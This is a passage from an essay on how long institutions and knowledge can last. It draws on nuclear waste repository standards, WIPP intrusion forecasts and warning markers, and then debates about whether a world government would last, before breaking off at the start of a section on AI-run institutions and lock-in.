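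A lawsuit led to a much longer standard for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository for spent fuel in Nevada. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to base its rules for the site on advice from the US National Academies. Their committee reported in 1995 that there was no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years, because exposure to radiation might peak much later. It recommended assessing the peak risk for as long as the geology remained predictable, which it put at about a million years. The EPA still chose 10,000 years in 2001. Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the limit because it was inconsistent with the Academies' advice.

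In 2008 the EPA issued a standard for the full million years. It limits a person's yearly dose to 0.15 millisieverts for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert after that. Even the higher limit is less than most people receive from natural sources. The government halted the Yucca Mountain project around 2010, so no working repository has had to meet the standard.

European rules also require passive safety, but make different assumptions about institutions. France's safety guidance lets designers assume that people will remember a deep repository for 500 years, but requires them to consider accidental intrusion after that. This conflicts less with the American 100-year limit than it seems to, since people can remember a site long after the guards have left.

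A 2011 European Union directive requires each member state to plan how long it will control a closed repository and how it will preserve knowledge of the site. Mraz quotes a 2017 European Commission review, which found that plans for deep repositories mostly did not cover the period after closure. For near-surface disposal, the plans that gave a control period set it at between 30 and 300 years. Three hundred years is long enough for most of the caesium-137 to decay, so an institution that lasts only that long can be adequate for some kinds of waste.

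### The forecasts for WIPP

Early calculations showed that no radioactive material would leave the WIPP repository for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed it. The main worry was therefore that people would drill into it by accident. The site lies in a region with oil, gas and potash, and a future drilling crew might not know the waste was there.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons and energy laboratory, assembled sixteen experts in 1990 to estimate this risk. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes the process. Professional societies, government agencies and public interest groups helped find 126 nominees from fields including law, physics, political science and climatology. Three professors chose the panel from the 70 who sent letters of interest in time. The experts visited WIPP,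 trained in estimating probabilities and each spent about two weeks on their analysis.

They worked in four teams of four, and each team divided the future in its own way. One team consisted of an astrophysicist who also wrote science fiction, a decision analyst, a geographer and a physical scientist turned social scientist.

| Team | How it divided possible futures | Accidental intrusion over 10,000 years |
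|---|---|---|
| Boston | Level of technology, population, price of materials, local industry and knowledge of WIPP | About 0.9 boreholes per square mile, all in the first few centuries |
| Southwest | Whether the US keeps control, and whether technology rises, declines or seesaws | About an 8% chance |
| Washington A | Resource use continues to grow, surges, is disrupted by war or political change, or settles at a low level | A 37% to 70% chance, depending on the team member |
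| Washington B | Resource prices, changes to the climate or water supply, and the government's ability to keep control | About 0.9 boreholes per square mile, all in the first few centuries |

The Southwest team put the chance that the United States would control the site for all 10,000 years at 0.1%. If the yearly hazard is constant, this implies a mean lifetime of about 1,450 years, more than six times that of Arbesman's empires. Yet the team also thought a change of control was highly likely within 200 years. Even if the chance of a change were only 50% in each 200 years, the chance of 10,000 years without one would be about 1 in 10^15, so the 0.1% is best read as "almost never".

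Three members of the Washington A team expected that, if present trends continued, the chance that active controls still existed would halve every 25 years, only slightly longer than the typical life of a national constitution. That leaves a 6% chance after 100 years and 0.4% after 200. They were more pessimistic than the EPA, which lets designers assume that controls work for the first century. In a future with low resource use, they put the chance of controls lasting 200 years at about 10%.

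The fourth member disagreed strongly. If present trends continued, he gave controls a 90% chance of lasting 200 years and no chance of lasting 2,000. He put the chance of intrusion at 7% with active controls, and his answers implied about 70% without them. He thought lasting control might substantially harm human rights.

Knowledge of the site would probably last longer than its guards. The Boston team gave a technologically advanced society a 75% chance of knowing precisely what WIPP was between 100 and 300 years after closure, and a 31% chance after 3,000 years. The 31% is an average of four answers: 85%, 20%, 20% and zero.

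In the Southwest team's forecast, three-quarters of the risk of intrusion came from the seesaw future, in which technology declines and later recovers. People would lose their records and control of the site during the decline, then regain the ability to drill. If technology only declined, people would eventually be unable to reach the waste, and if it only advanced, they would probably detect the waste or be able to make it harmless. Continued US control reduced the chance of intrusion in the seesaw future only from 13.8% to 9.3%, because the government could still forget what was buried there.

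### Whether anyone can predict intrusion

Congress had also asked the National Academies whether anyone could scientifically predict the chance of human intrusion into Yucca Mountain over 10,000 years. Their 1995 report concluded that no one could, and that there was no basis for assuming active controls could protect the repository for that long. The committee instead recommended assuming that someone drills a single borehole through a canister, then calculating whether the repository would still protect people adequately.

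Neill (1995), writing for a group that reviewed WIPP's safety, argued in *Non-Conservative Assumptions in the 1992 Performance Assessment* that Sandia had obtained its intrusion probabilities improperly and that this had made the estimated releases too low.

Later drilling figures support the concern that the numbers were too low. Rules issued in 1996 require WIPP's analysts to assume that drilling will continue at the region's average rate for the previous century. Mraz reports that this gives 67.3 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, and that an increase in drilling could raise the figure to 148. The Boston and Washington B teams expected only about 0.35 per square kilometre, because they thought drilling for resources would end within 300 to 500 years. But even for the first 500 years, the lower official rate gives 3.4 boreholes per square kilometre, about ten times what these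 teams expected. The official figure isn't a realistic forecast either, since oil and gas drilling is unlikely to continue at the same rate for 10,000 years.

Some specialists kept using expert forecasts after the National Academies' report. *Assessing the Probability of Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (2001), a study of two waste sites in Nevada, accepted that more data could not much reduce uncertainty about future institutions and societies. Its team therefore asked experts, although the National Academies had treated similar uncertainty as a reason not to estimate a probability.

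The Academies' position is more convincing on the probabilities. The WIPP teams received the same information and still gave totals ranging from 8% to 70%, with no way to check which was right. The forecasts were more useful for identifying ways a repository might fail, such as the seesaw pattern. Hora and colleagues also thought the qualitative findings were perhaps the experts' most valuable contribution.

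### How far the lesson applies to existential risk

The main design lesson is to build protection that still works after the institution that built it is gone. The institution then has to last for a much shorter time. With a mean lifetime of 220 years and a constant hazard, an institution has a 63% chance of surviving the century it takes to fill and close a repository like Onkalo, but a negligible chance of surviving to guard the waste for 10,000 years.

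Some measures against existential risk have lasting effects of this kind. The missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty stayed destroyed after the treaty ended, though both countries still had the knowledge and industry to build new ones. Destroying a stock of engineered pathogens would similarly remove the danger of a leak from that stock without stopping anyone from making more.

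Nuclear waste is a limited amount of material in a known place, and it slowly becomes less dangerous. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen or a dangerous AI system does not decay, and people can copy it easily. Even if a collapse destroyed that knowledge, a later society could rediscover it before rebuilding the institutions that had controlled it. This would be the seesaw future again, except that the danger would come from the recovered technology rather than a buried object.

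Waste planners also limited their task to accidents. Mraz quotes a 1980 US Department of Energy document that made future societies responsible for the risks of their own "deliberate and informed acts". That limit is reasonable for a repository, because anyone digging up the waste would have to get through hundreds of metres of rock and would mostly endanger people nearby. But a group that built a pathogen to cause a pandemic would be acting deliberately and knowingly, so a protective arrangement would have to stop the kind of act that the waste planners left out.

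Preserving institutions and knowledge can also create risks. The Boston team estimated a 50% to 70% chance, depending on the period, that a society with moderate or high technology would reopen WIPP to store more waste, which could release some of what was already there. It also thought weapons tests at the site were possible only if people remembered exactly what WIPP was. Similarly, an inspectorate that kept detailed records of dangerous pathogens to recognise them would also be keeping instructions that someone might misuse.

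The National Academies' borehole test may apply to existential risk better than burial does. Planners could assume that the inspectorate has failed and someone has released an engineered pathogen, then ask whether enough people would survive to rebuild. Isolated refuges, stored food and protective equipment would all improve the chances, even with no inspectors left. But a repository can pass the test despite some harm, because a borehole harms a limited number of people, while a protective arrangement fails if even one release prevents humanity from recovering. Most of these defences also need upkeep. If respirators lasted 20 years in storage, someone would have to replace them about 500 times in 10,000 years.

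## Keeping knowledge of a waste repository alive

A sealed repository works without guards, but a drilling crew could still break into it by accident if nobody remembers what is there. Governments have therefore looked for ways to warn people up to 10,000 years from now. Making a message that lasts may be easier than getting people to preserve and heed it. In most known cases of lost or ignored warnings, people stopped looking after the records or acting on them, often within decades.

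### The task force and the atomic priesthood

In the early 1980s, the US Department of Energy set up the Human Interference Task Force to find ways to prevent accidental intrusion into repositories. One of its suggestions, as Mraz describes, was to surround a site with seven-metre obelisks carrying warnings at several levels of detail.

Thomas Sebeok, a linguist who advised the task force, proposed an "atomic priesthood", a commission of physicists, radiation doctors, linguists and other experts that would choose its own new members. Only they would know the truth about the site, while everyone else would inherit legends and rituals meant to keep them away out of superstition. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) traces the idea to the nuclear engineer Alvin Weinberg, who wrote in 1972 that nuclear energy would need unusually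 long-lived institutions.

The priesthood would be very vulnerable to value drift. If its members began to use the secret for their own power, outsiders would not know enough to notice. The legends would also deter only people who believed them. Similarly, sacred status did not protect England's monasteries from Henry VIII.

Sebeok's less famous but more practical advice was to plan no more than three generations ahead, with each period's guardians updating the message for the next. A single failed handover could break the chain, as with a constitution that expires every 19 years. He also recommended using as many different channels as possible, so that the message would not depend on one chain.

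A German journal then asked a dozen scholars of signs and symbols how to inform people about nuclear waste over the next 10,000 years. Françoise Bastide and Paolo Fabbri suggested breeding cats that change colour near radiation, and spreading songs and stories that tell people to move away if their cat changes colour. Their article, published only in German, was almost forgotten until a New York radio reporter took up the idea. It has since inspired a documentary, a song and T-shirts, but it survived because someone found it entertaining, which is hard to plan for.

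### Two designs for the New Mexico desert

For WIPP, the repository in New Mexico, Sandia asked two teams of experts to design markers and estimate how well they would work. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski 1993) reports the results. Team A's six members included an anthropologist and a linguist, and Team B's seven included the astronomer Frank Drake and the artist Jon Lomberg.

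The teams agreed on much of the design. Both wanted large earth banks, inscribed stone monoliths, small buried messages and rooms containing more detailed information, with further records kept elsewhere. The text would describe the danger truthfully in several languages. Both teams chose common rock so that nobody would want to carry it off.

The two teams disagreed about whether the site itself should frighten people. Team A wanted visitors to feel dread before they read anything. Its best-known design, the Landscape of Thorns, covers the site with giant spikes pointing in odd directions. The team's signs include faces showing horror and sickness, and it left the centre without a monument to suggest that nothing there was worth finding. Team B preferred a plain layout that would draw visitors to the centre, where they would find the fullest explanation. It relied more on picture stories,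 although these work only if people read the pictures in the intended order.

Team A's members gave separate estimates, while Team B agreed on one set. The table gives the range of all seven estimates for people exploring for minerals. The last two columns come from multiplying each survival estimate by the matching estimate for understanding.

| Technology of the future society | Markers survive 10,000 years | People understand them if they survive | Both, after 10,000 years | Both, after 500 years |
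|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than today | 50–85% | 40–99% | 20–84% | 77–97% |
| Similar to today | 50–75% | 20–95% | 12–53% | 77–93% |
| Less advanced than today | 40–85% | 1–50% | Under 1% to 40% | 54–88% |

The experts disagreed much more about future readers than about the stones. The very low figures for less advanced societies matter less, because such societies would probably struggle to drill 655 metres down. The figures for the first 500 years are more encouraging, and two of the four teams that had forecast intrusion at WIPP expected all the drilling to happen in that period. But the experts' figures, like those forecasts, are judgements that nobody can test.

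The study also assumed that people who understood the warning would stay away. The estimates therefore leave out anyone who understands it but drills anyway because they disbelieve it or think the oil is worth the risk.

The Environmental Protection Agency later approved a plan for WIPP with 32 monoliths around the site and 16 more around an information centre. By 2016 officials were reconsidering the plan, and some specialists had argued that huge monuments were out of proportion to the risk.

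### Warnings ignored and waste forgotten

Japan's tsunami stones show that a warning protects people only if they act on it. Hundreds of these stones stand along the north-east coast, some of them centuries old. In the hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone set up after the tsunami of 1933 bears an instruction not to build homes below it. Residents obeyed, and the tsunami of March 2011 stopped short of their houses. In many other places people had built on low ground despite the stones, often trusting modern sea walls. Fishing families also had good reasons to live near the harbour, just as a future society might have good reasons to drill at a repository site.

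Aneyoshi's stone was less than 80 years old in 2011, so older residents could have heard about the disaster from survivors. The stone is therefore better evidence for combining a marker with living memory than for relying on a marker alone.

Waste sites provide more direct evidence. At Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington state, workers buried radioactive waste between 1945 and 1975 in places that seemed remote at the time, and left some of it unmarked to avoid drawing attention. People later found it while digging for other purposes, and the surviving records were inadequate. At Maxey Flats, another American site, poor records and lost knowledge led to huge clean-up costs, according to a speech reported by JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association.

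Records can also survive but be unusable. When Hungary renewed the licence of a waste facility, the facility's staff still had data from earlier investigations but could not tell how their predecessors had processed it, so they had to repeat some of the sampling and measurements. In another case, a team dismantling a nuclear facility spent more than a quarter of the project's time reconstructing basic information, and the new surveys this required exposed workers to additional radiation.

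The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on nuclear safety and waste, also examined 21 non-nuclear landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States that had been forgotten or poorly recorded. Physical decay of the records seemed to be the least important cause of lost information. More important causes included staff changes, lack of money, bankruptcy, war and deliberate destruction by people who wanted to avoid prosecution or embarrassment.

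The researchers selected cases in which knowledge had been lost, so these cases can't show how often that happens. In many of them, nobody had planned to preserve the information, so a dedicated programme might do better. Still, they show that an institution can lose knowledge of a site long before the institution itself ends. Estimates of how long a protective arrangement would last may therefore be too optimistic if they are based only on how long similar institutions exist.

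### From scaring people away to keeping watch

From 2011 to 2018, the Nuclear Energy Agency ran a programme with organisations from 14 countries on preserving records, knowledge and memory. The agency wanted to keep future people informed, so that they could avoid accidents and make their own decisions about the waste, including whether to dig it up. Earlier planners had mostly treated future people as intruders to scare away, and some had hoped that everyone would forget the site.

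The agency rejected deliberate forgetting because no government can order its successors to forget, ignorance would not stop someone from drilling by accident, and governments have to keep track of material that could be used in weapons. The Hanford case supports the agency's position, since hiding the waste there made accidental discovery more likely.

The new aim was oversight, which the International Commission on Radiological Protection describes as "watchful care" by society. The agency wants oversight to continue for as long as possible, but does not make the repository's safety depend on it. It divides the future into about a century before closure, a middle period of perhaps 1,000 years when people still watch the site, and the time after oversight ends. Earlier research had concentrated on the first and last periods, although a warning must survive the middle one to reach anyone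 later.

The programme listed 35 methods in nine groups. The main ones could fail for different reasons.

| Method | What it provides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Archives | Detailed records in professional care | War, budget cuts, or nobody able to interpret the records |
| Key information file | About 40 pages for non-specialists, with many copies | Changes in language, or nobody updating it |
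| Set of essential records | The selected documents needed to understand the repository | The selection leaves out something people later need |
| Markers | A warning at the site that needs no staff | Erosion, vandalism, misreading or disbelief |
| Time capsules | Sealed information for a later date | Nobody finds or opens them |
| Local culture | Museums, schools, art and stories that keep people interested | People move away or give the site a new meaning |

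France already combines several of these methods. Its waste agency, Andra, keeps records on durable paper at two sites, updates them every five years and works with local committees. Its researchers have also developed a sapphire disc that holds 40,000 pages and could last a million years. However, the disc can be broken with a hammer, and reading it requires a microscope.

Combining methods helps much less if they share a weakness, as with the hypothetical pathogen detectors run by five states. Archives, the key information file and the essential records could all fail at once if they depended on the same government. The agency therefore recommends spreading the methods among local, national and international bodies, and making each method refer to the others. For example, a marker could show where to look for an archive.

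Laws do not yet fully reflect this approach. All 12 countries whose rules the programme compared legally require record-keeping, mostly for licensing, but none requires anyone to preserve the ability to understand the records. The rules also rarely specify who will be responsible long after closure, even though memory is especially easy to lose when one body hands its duties to another.

### The agency's work since then

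The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) records a 2022 workshop in Dessel, Belgium, near a planned surface repository for short-lived waste. The local communities had accepted the repository on several conditions, including a visitor centre, Tabloo, that also serves as a community centre. They want such benefits to last for the roughly 300 years that the waste stays active. People who use the building for other reasons may remember the waste longer than people who only pass a warning sign, though it is far too early to know.

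Cornelius Holtorf, a heritage researcher, has questioned whether anyone can hand down a fixed message. Planners want later societies to preserve accurate history, but societies usually keep the parts of the past they find useful and reinterpret those parts as their needs change. Holtorf recommends continually translating the message for new settings instead of trying to keep it unchanged. Translation keeps the message understandable, but each generation may introduce errors.

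Martin Kunze, who chaired the agency's expert group, proposed a short "nuclear message" for readers a million years from now. It would identify the waste using the periodic table, because he reasoned that any society able to reach a deep repository would know the same chemical elements. Such a society would plausibly put the elements in the same order, but the table's layout is partly a convention. The message would be easy to copy and would point readers to the key information file.

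The participants did not settle whether forgetting might be better. The expert group decided to write practical guidance for key information files, drawing on French and Swedish experience. That work was still going on in June 2026, when about 20 members of the agency's current group on archiving and awareness discussed the file at a workshop (Holtorf 2026, *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste*).

### Should each generation guard the waste?

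Some opponents of sealed repositories want people to keep guarding the waste, an approach called rolling stewardship. Edwards and Del Tredici (2013) argued for this approach in *Examples of Rolling Stewardship Beyond One or Two Generations*, on behalf of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. They opposed a repository planned near Lake Huron, which its developer dropped in 2020 after the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted against it.

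Under rolling stewardship, the waste stays retrievable. Each generation monitors it, moves it into better containers when necessary, and gives the next the knowledge and money to continue, until someone finds a way to destroy the waste or make it harmless. Edwards and Del Tredici suggest a ceremonial "changing of the guard" about every 20 years. They argue mainly that nobody can check a prediction about rock over hundreds of thousands of years. If a sealed repository leaked, people might not notice for a long time, and by then might lack the knowledge to repair it.

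The panel reviewing the repository asked for examples of stewardship that had lasted more than one or two generations. Edwards and Del Tredici admitted that these were hard to find, and cited places where disposal had failed and people had to take charge of the waste again, such as the Asse II salt mine in Germany. These cases are good evidence against careless disposal, but they don't show that stewardship can last.

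Edwards and Del Tredici also pointed to Canada's plan for spent fuel, which allows up to 300 years of monitoring. They asked why stewardship, if it can work for 300 years, could not work for another 300. But the risk of failure accumulates. Even with a 95% chance of success in each 300-year period, stewardship would have only about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

In *Deep geological repositories for used nuclear fuel*, the nuclear scientist Jeremy Whitlock argues that surface storage, rather than deep burial, abandons the waste, because the institutions guarding it are certain to disappear eventually. Ice sheets up to four kilometres thick have covered much of the northern continents roughly every 100,000 years, and would destroy any store on the surface. Whitlock also thinks the generation with the means to solve the problem should not leave the work to its descendants.

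The Nuclear Energy Agency points out that future people will have to live with the waste under either plan, so the most anyone can promise them is to avoid an undue burden. Rolling stewardship gives them more choice but also more work, which they can't safely refuse.

The two plans differ most in what happens if people stop looking after the waste. A repository still has rock and clay to contain it, while the containers in a surface store eventually corrode with nobody there to replace them. Given how quickly institutions have lost track of their own waste, the sealed repository is the safer choice over thousands of years. A leak could go unnoticed, which is a good reason to monitor the repository for a long time before sealing it, as the Canadian plan allows.

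## Would a world government last?

Rock can contain buried nuclear waste without guards, but a ban on engineered pathogens would need someone to enforce it for as long as people knew how to make them. Some theorists think a world government could enforce such a ban for much longer than any past state has lasted, partly because it would have no rivals to conquer it. Unification would probably help, but many large states have fallen from within, and a world government could too.

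### What a world system of governance would do

Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as a set of global political institutions that would greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have accepted authority to settle their disputes, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a union of sovereign states, like a worldwide European Union, or a single state that controls all armed force. They take no position on which is more likely, because they think either would reduce extinction risk in similar ways.

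The main benefit of a world government would be preventing war between great powers. Jebari and Adler argue that only such a war would involve enough weapons to threaten extinction, and doubt that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would do so. Ending military rivalry would also help in peacetime, since rivals rush to develop dangerous technology and neglect safety. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox.

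A global authority could also penalise countries that leave others to pay for protection, and it could run projects that no country would trust another to run. Carl Sagan argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase extinction risk unless trusted global institutions existed, because someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

Some of these benefits follow from the definition, since a body that failed to reduce war would not count as a world system of governance. The question is whether actual institutions could meet the definition and keep meeting it for thousands of years.

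### Would it reduce the risk by enough?

Thorstad doubts that political unity would make enough difference. A national government has reason to protect its own citizens, while a world government would have reason to protect everyone. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, and the United States has about 4%. By the reasoning in *High risk, low reward*, a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk as these countries have now. Even on the generous assumption that the risk also fell twentyfold, from 20% a century to 1%, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

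Jebari and Adler reply that world governance would work mainly by changing the situation governments face, rather than how much they care about the risk. Suppose two powers are racing to build a dangerous weapon. Each would prefer that neither had it, but neither can safely stop alone. An authority able to inspect both and enforce a ban could end the race even if their leaders cared no more about humanity than before.

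This is a good answer for risks that come from rivalry, which may include much of the risk from nuclear weapons, AI and biological weapons. It is weaker for risks from laboratory accidents or terrorist groups. An elected world government might also neglect dangers beyond the next election, as Thorstad says many national governments do. Jebari and Adler accept that it is hard to predict how much the risk would fall.

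### Could a world government form?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that a world government could form. He argues that states compete for power to protect themselves because no authority stands above them, and that the strongest use international institutions for their own ends. Other states therefore have good reason not to give up their sovereignty peacefully. He also thinks conquest would not unite the world, because oceans make it too hard for one state to control distant great powers.

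Jebari and Adler do not take up the dispute about institutions, but they think Mearsheimer overestimates how much oceans hinder conquest. Nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberattacks give modern states a much longer reach than the British Empire had. But distance is no longer the main obstacle, because rivals can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and better fleets and drones do not remove that threat.

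Jebari and Adler would expect a world system of governance within a few centuries if global institutions and trade kept growing as they have. Trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. Recent withdrawals from international organisations show that such trends can reverse.

### Wendt and the struggle for recognition

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state will eventually form whether or not anyone plans it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a single army or leader, and countries could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics.

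Wendt starts from the idea that people and groups want safety and also want others to recognise them as equals with rights. A conqueror can refuse this recognition for a time, but the conquered will keep resisting, as colonised peoples did until the European empires broke up. Meanwhile, competition between states makes weapons more destructive, so fighting for recognition does more harm.

States therefore move, with setbacks, from treating each other as enemies to accepting each other's sovereignty, then to settling disputes peacefully, and then to defending each other against attack. Even that last stage is unstable because any state can leave, rearm and attack. Recognition is secure only when someone can enforce it, which requires a world state. Wendt guessed in a January 2003 draft that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though Jebari and Adler give his estimate as about 200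 years.

Jebari and Adler cite Wendt to support the view that a world system of governance would be stable. But Wendt accepts that a world state might not last forever, since outside shocks could bring it down. He claims that nothing inherent in a world state would force it to collapse, and that the pressures that created it would tend to restore it.

That kind of stability may not be enough to keep existential risk low. Suppose world states last 500 years on average, with gaps of 50 years between them. A world state would exist about 91% of the time, but there would be about 18 gaps in 10,000 years. If the risk in each gap returned to Ord's one in six per century, the chance of a catastrophe over that period would be about 81%, even with no risk between the gaps.

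Enforceable rights also seem unlikely to end violent struggles for recognition. Wendt expects people to keep making new demands but thinks a world state would settle them by law. The United States had a constitution, courts and a federal army in 1861, but still fought a civil war over slavery and secession. Force can hold a state together for a while, but Wendt acknowledges that some states have broken up despite it.

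### Deudney's alternative to a world state

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, agrees that nuclear weapons have left states unable to protect their people on their own, but does not think a world state is the only remedy. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts Deudney's proposal for mutual restraint, balanced power and strong arms-control institutions with the view that only an authoritative world state can prevent nuclear war.

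In one version, which Cabrera describes in an interview with Deudney, a global agency would hold part of the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons. Neither a government nor the agency could then launch them alone. Deudney also wants to separate weapons from the people who could use them and slow down any decision to use them. The aim is to prevent nuclear war without creating a central power that could turn its weapons on everyone else.

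This design has an advantage over a world state because it could fail safely for a time. If the agency collapsed and its part of the launch codes was lost, existing weapons might become harder to use. But a government with enough time and expertise could replace the locks or build new weapons. Pathogens have no launch codes, so controlling them would require continuous inspection of laboratories.

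Jebari and Adler report that Deudney expects such a system to be stable, at least while Earth is the only geopolitical actor. They also cite Francis Fukuyama and other liberals, who expect democracy to spread and democracies not to fight each other. But if Wendt is right that only a world state is stable, a union of sovereign democracies is not. So Jebari and Adler can't rely on each theorist's confidence in a different system while staying neutral about which one will form.

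They conclude that a world system of governance would make the next centuries and "perhaps" millennia survivable, but accept that this may not support a future of a billion years.

### Despotism, collapse and permanence

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then fall into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states. Wendt answers that modern technology makes it possible to enforce laws worldwide, but agrees that a world despotism would be unstable, because its subjects would lack recognition.

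The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more open to the idea that a world order could last forever. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could let many different people and groups pursue their own goals. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

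By definition, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence, so we should expect it to last. It is harder to show that a real government could have that power, which no state in the historical record has had. Bostrom suggests that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies prevented internal challenges. A government might, for example, try to prevent them through enforcement by AI.

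The economist Bryan Caplan worries about a totalitarian world state for similar reasons. In extracts from a book chapter on Econlib (2005), he writes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on choosing successors who will keep the system going. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world state would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice.

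A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that freer countries have ended totalitarian rule both by force, as in Nazi Germany, and by example, as in the Soviet bloc. Neither could happen to a world state. According to Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He admitted that this estimate involved guesswork.

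Kant and Wendt therefore expect a world despotism to fall apart, while Caplan thinks it could last because it would be worldwide. The few relevant cases do not settle the matter. North Korea has lasted 78 years and passed power from father to son twice, despite having a rich, democratic rival next door, but this is little evidence about whether a totalitarian regime could last a thousand years. *Stable totalitarianism*, an EA Forum overview, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse. A world state would remove the threat of foreign war, but its people could still resist and its leaders could still fight over who ruled next.

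If Caplan is right, a world government's durability could be a danger. A permanent world tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. Surveillance that made a good world government harder to overthrow would also help a bad one become permanent.

### How much does removing conquest help?

The argument that a world government would outlast other states depends partly on how often states end through conquest. Chinese history offers a rough test because dynasties that ruled all or most of China often had no neighbour of comparable size, although nomadic and semi-nomadic peoples to the north could still threaten them.

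| Dynasty | Years | Length | Immediate cause of its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 221–206 BCE | 15 | Rebellion |
| Western Han | 206 BCE–9 CE | 214 | A regent took the throne |
| Xin | 9–23 | 14 | Rebellion |
| Eastern Han | 25–220 | 195 | A warlord's son took the throne |
| Western Jin | 266–316 | 50 | Conquest, after a civil war |
| Sui | 581–618 | 37 | Rebellion |
| Tang | 618–907 | 289 | A military governor took the throne |
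| Northern Song | 960–1127 | 167 | Conquest |
| Yuan | 1271–1368 | 97 | Rebellion |
| Ming | 1368–1644 | 276 | Rebels took Beijing shortly before the Manchus did |
| Qing | 1644–1912 | 268 | Revolution |

These eleven dynasties lasted 1,622 years in total, an average of 147 years each. Only two ended mainly through conquest. If the other causes had continued at the same rate, removing conquest would have cut the yearly risk of collapse by 18% and raised the mean lifetime to about 180 years. The Ming and Qing are less clear, because foreign wars weakened both before they fell. If they also count as conquests, removing conquest would have raised the mean to only about 232 years.

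The sample is small. Officials also often kept working under a new dynasty, so counting these endings overstates how often government stopped functioning. But some interruptions were very long. After the Eastern Han fell in 220, China was divided for most of the next 370 years.

Conquest probably matters more for smaller states. In the simulations of large-scale states described earlier, neighbours annexed 70% of states but none of the largest empires. The next table applies different shares for conquest to the 220-year mean lifetime of Arbesman's empires, assuming that the remaining hazard is constant.

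| Share of endings that unification prevents | Mean lifetime | Chance of 1,000 years | Chance of 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 years | 1.1% | 2 in 10^20 |
| 18%, as for Chinese dynasties | About 270 years | 2.4% | 7 in 10^17 |
| 70%, as in the simulations | About 730 years | 26% | 1 in 840,000 |
| 99% | 22,000 years | 96% | 63% |

A world government would have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years only if unification prevented about 99.8% of the endings that states otherwise face. Nothing in the historical record suggests that foreign conquest accounts for nearly that many.

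The calculation also assumes that internal and external dangers are independent, which they are not. Losing a foreign war can cause a revolution, as in Russia in 1917, so a world without foreign wars might have fewer revolutions. But conquerors often attack states that are already falling apart. Many of those states would soon have collapsed anyway, so removing conquest would add less time than the table suggests.

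Rivals can also help keep a state working. Fear of invasion gives competing elites a reason to cooperate and governments a reason to reform. Bostrom points out that other states can overtake a badly run country, take in its emigrants, pass on new technology or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton would have none of these correctives, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Growing inequality, extraction and the other suspected causes of state ageing could therefore do more damage in a world state than in an ordinary one.

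Conquest has been rare since 1945 and far fewer states have died violently, but coups, revolutions and elected leaders have continued to overturn regimes. This suggests that secure borders alone are not enough to make governments last.

### One government or many?

A world government could be worth having even if it lasted no longer than an ordinary state. Suppose ten countries can each make a dangerous pathogen, and everyone is safe only if all ten enforce a ban. If the governments last 220 years on average and end independently of one another, and each country's ban ends with its government, the first failure will come after 22 years on average. A world government with the same mean lifetime would keep the ban in force ten times as long.

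For other tasks, a single government is worse. Separate national systems for detecting outbreaks can back each other up, but under a world government a single bad decision or civil war could shut down every system at once. The government could reduce this danger by letting regions run their own systems, with separate staff and money. But the more independent the regions were, the easier it would be for one to secede or ignore a ban.

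The end of a world government could also be more dangerous than the end of an ordinary state. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 the other three had transferred all their warheads to Russia, and the United States had helped negotiate and pay for the transfers. If a world government broke up, its regions might inherit its weapons and laboratories, but there would be no outside power to help them agree on who should keep what.

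## AI-run institutions and claims of million-year stability

A world government would have no foreign enemies, but it would still depend on soldiers, officials and leaders who grow old and change their minds. AI systems might one day do all their work. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. If they are right, the lifetimes of past institutions are a poor guide to how long a protective arrangement could last. They make a strong case that such an institution could preserve information for that long, but a weaker one that AI systems would keep applying a goal as its founders meant it.

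### What the argument claims

The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It does not require superhuman AI. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that very stable institutions would be technically feasible for someone willing to pay for them, possibly some time after AGI arrives. They say little about whether anyone will build them.

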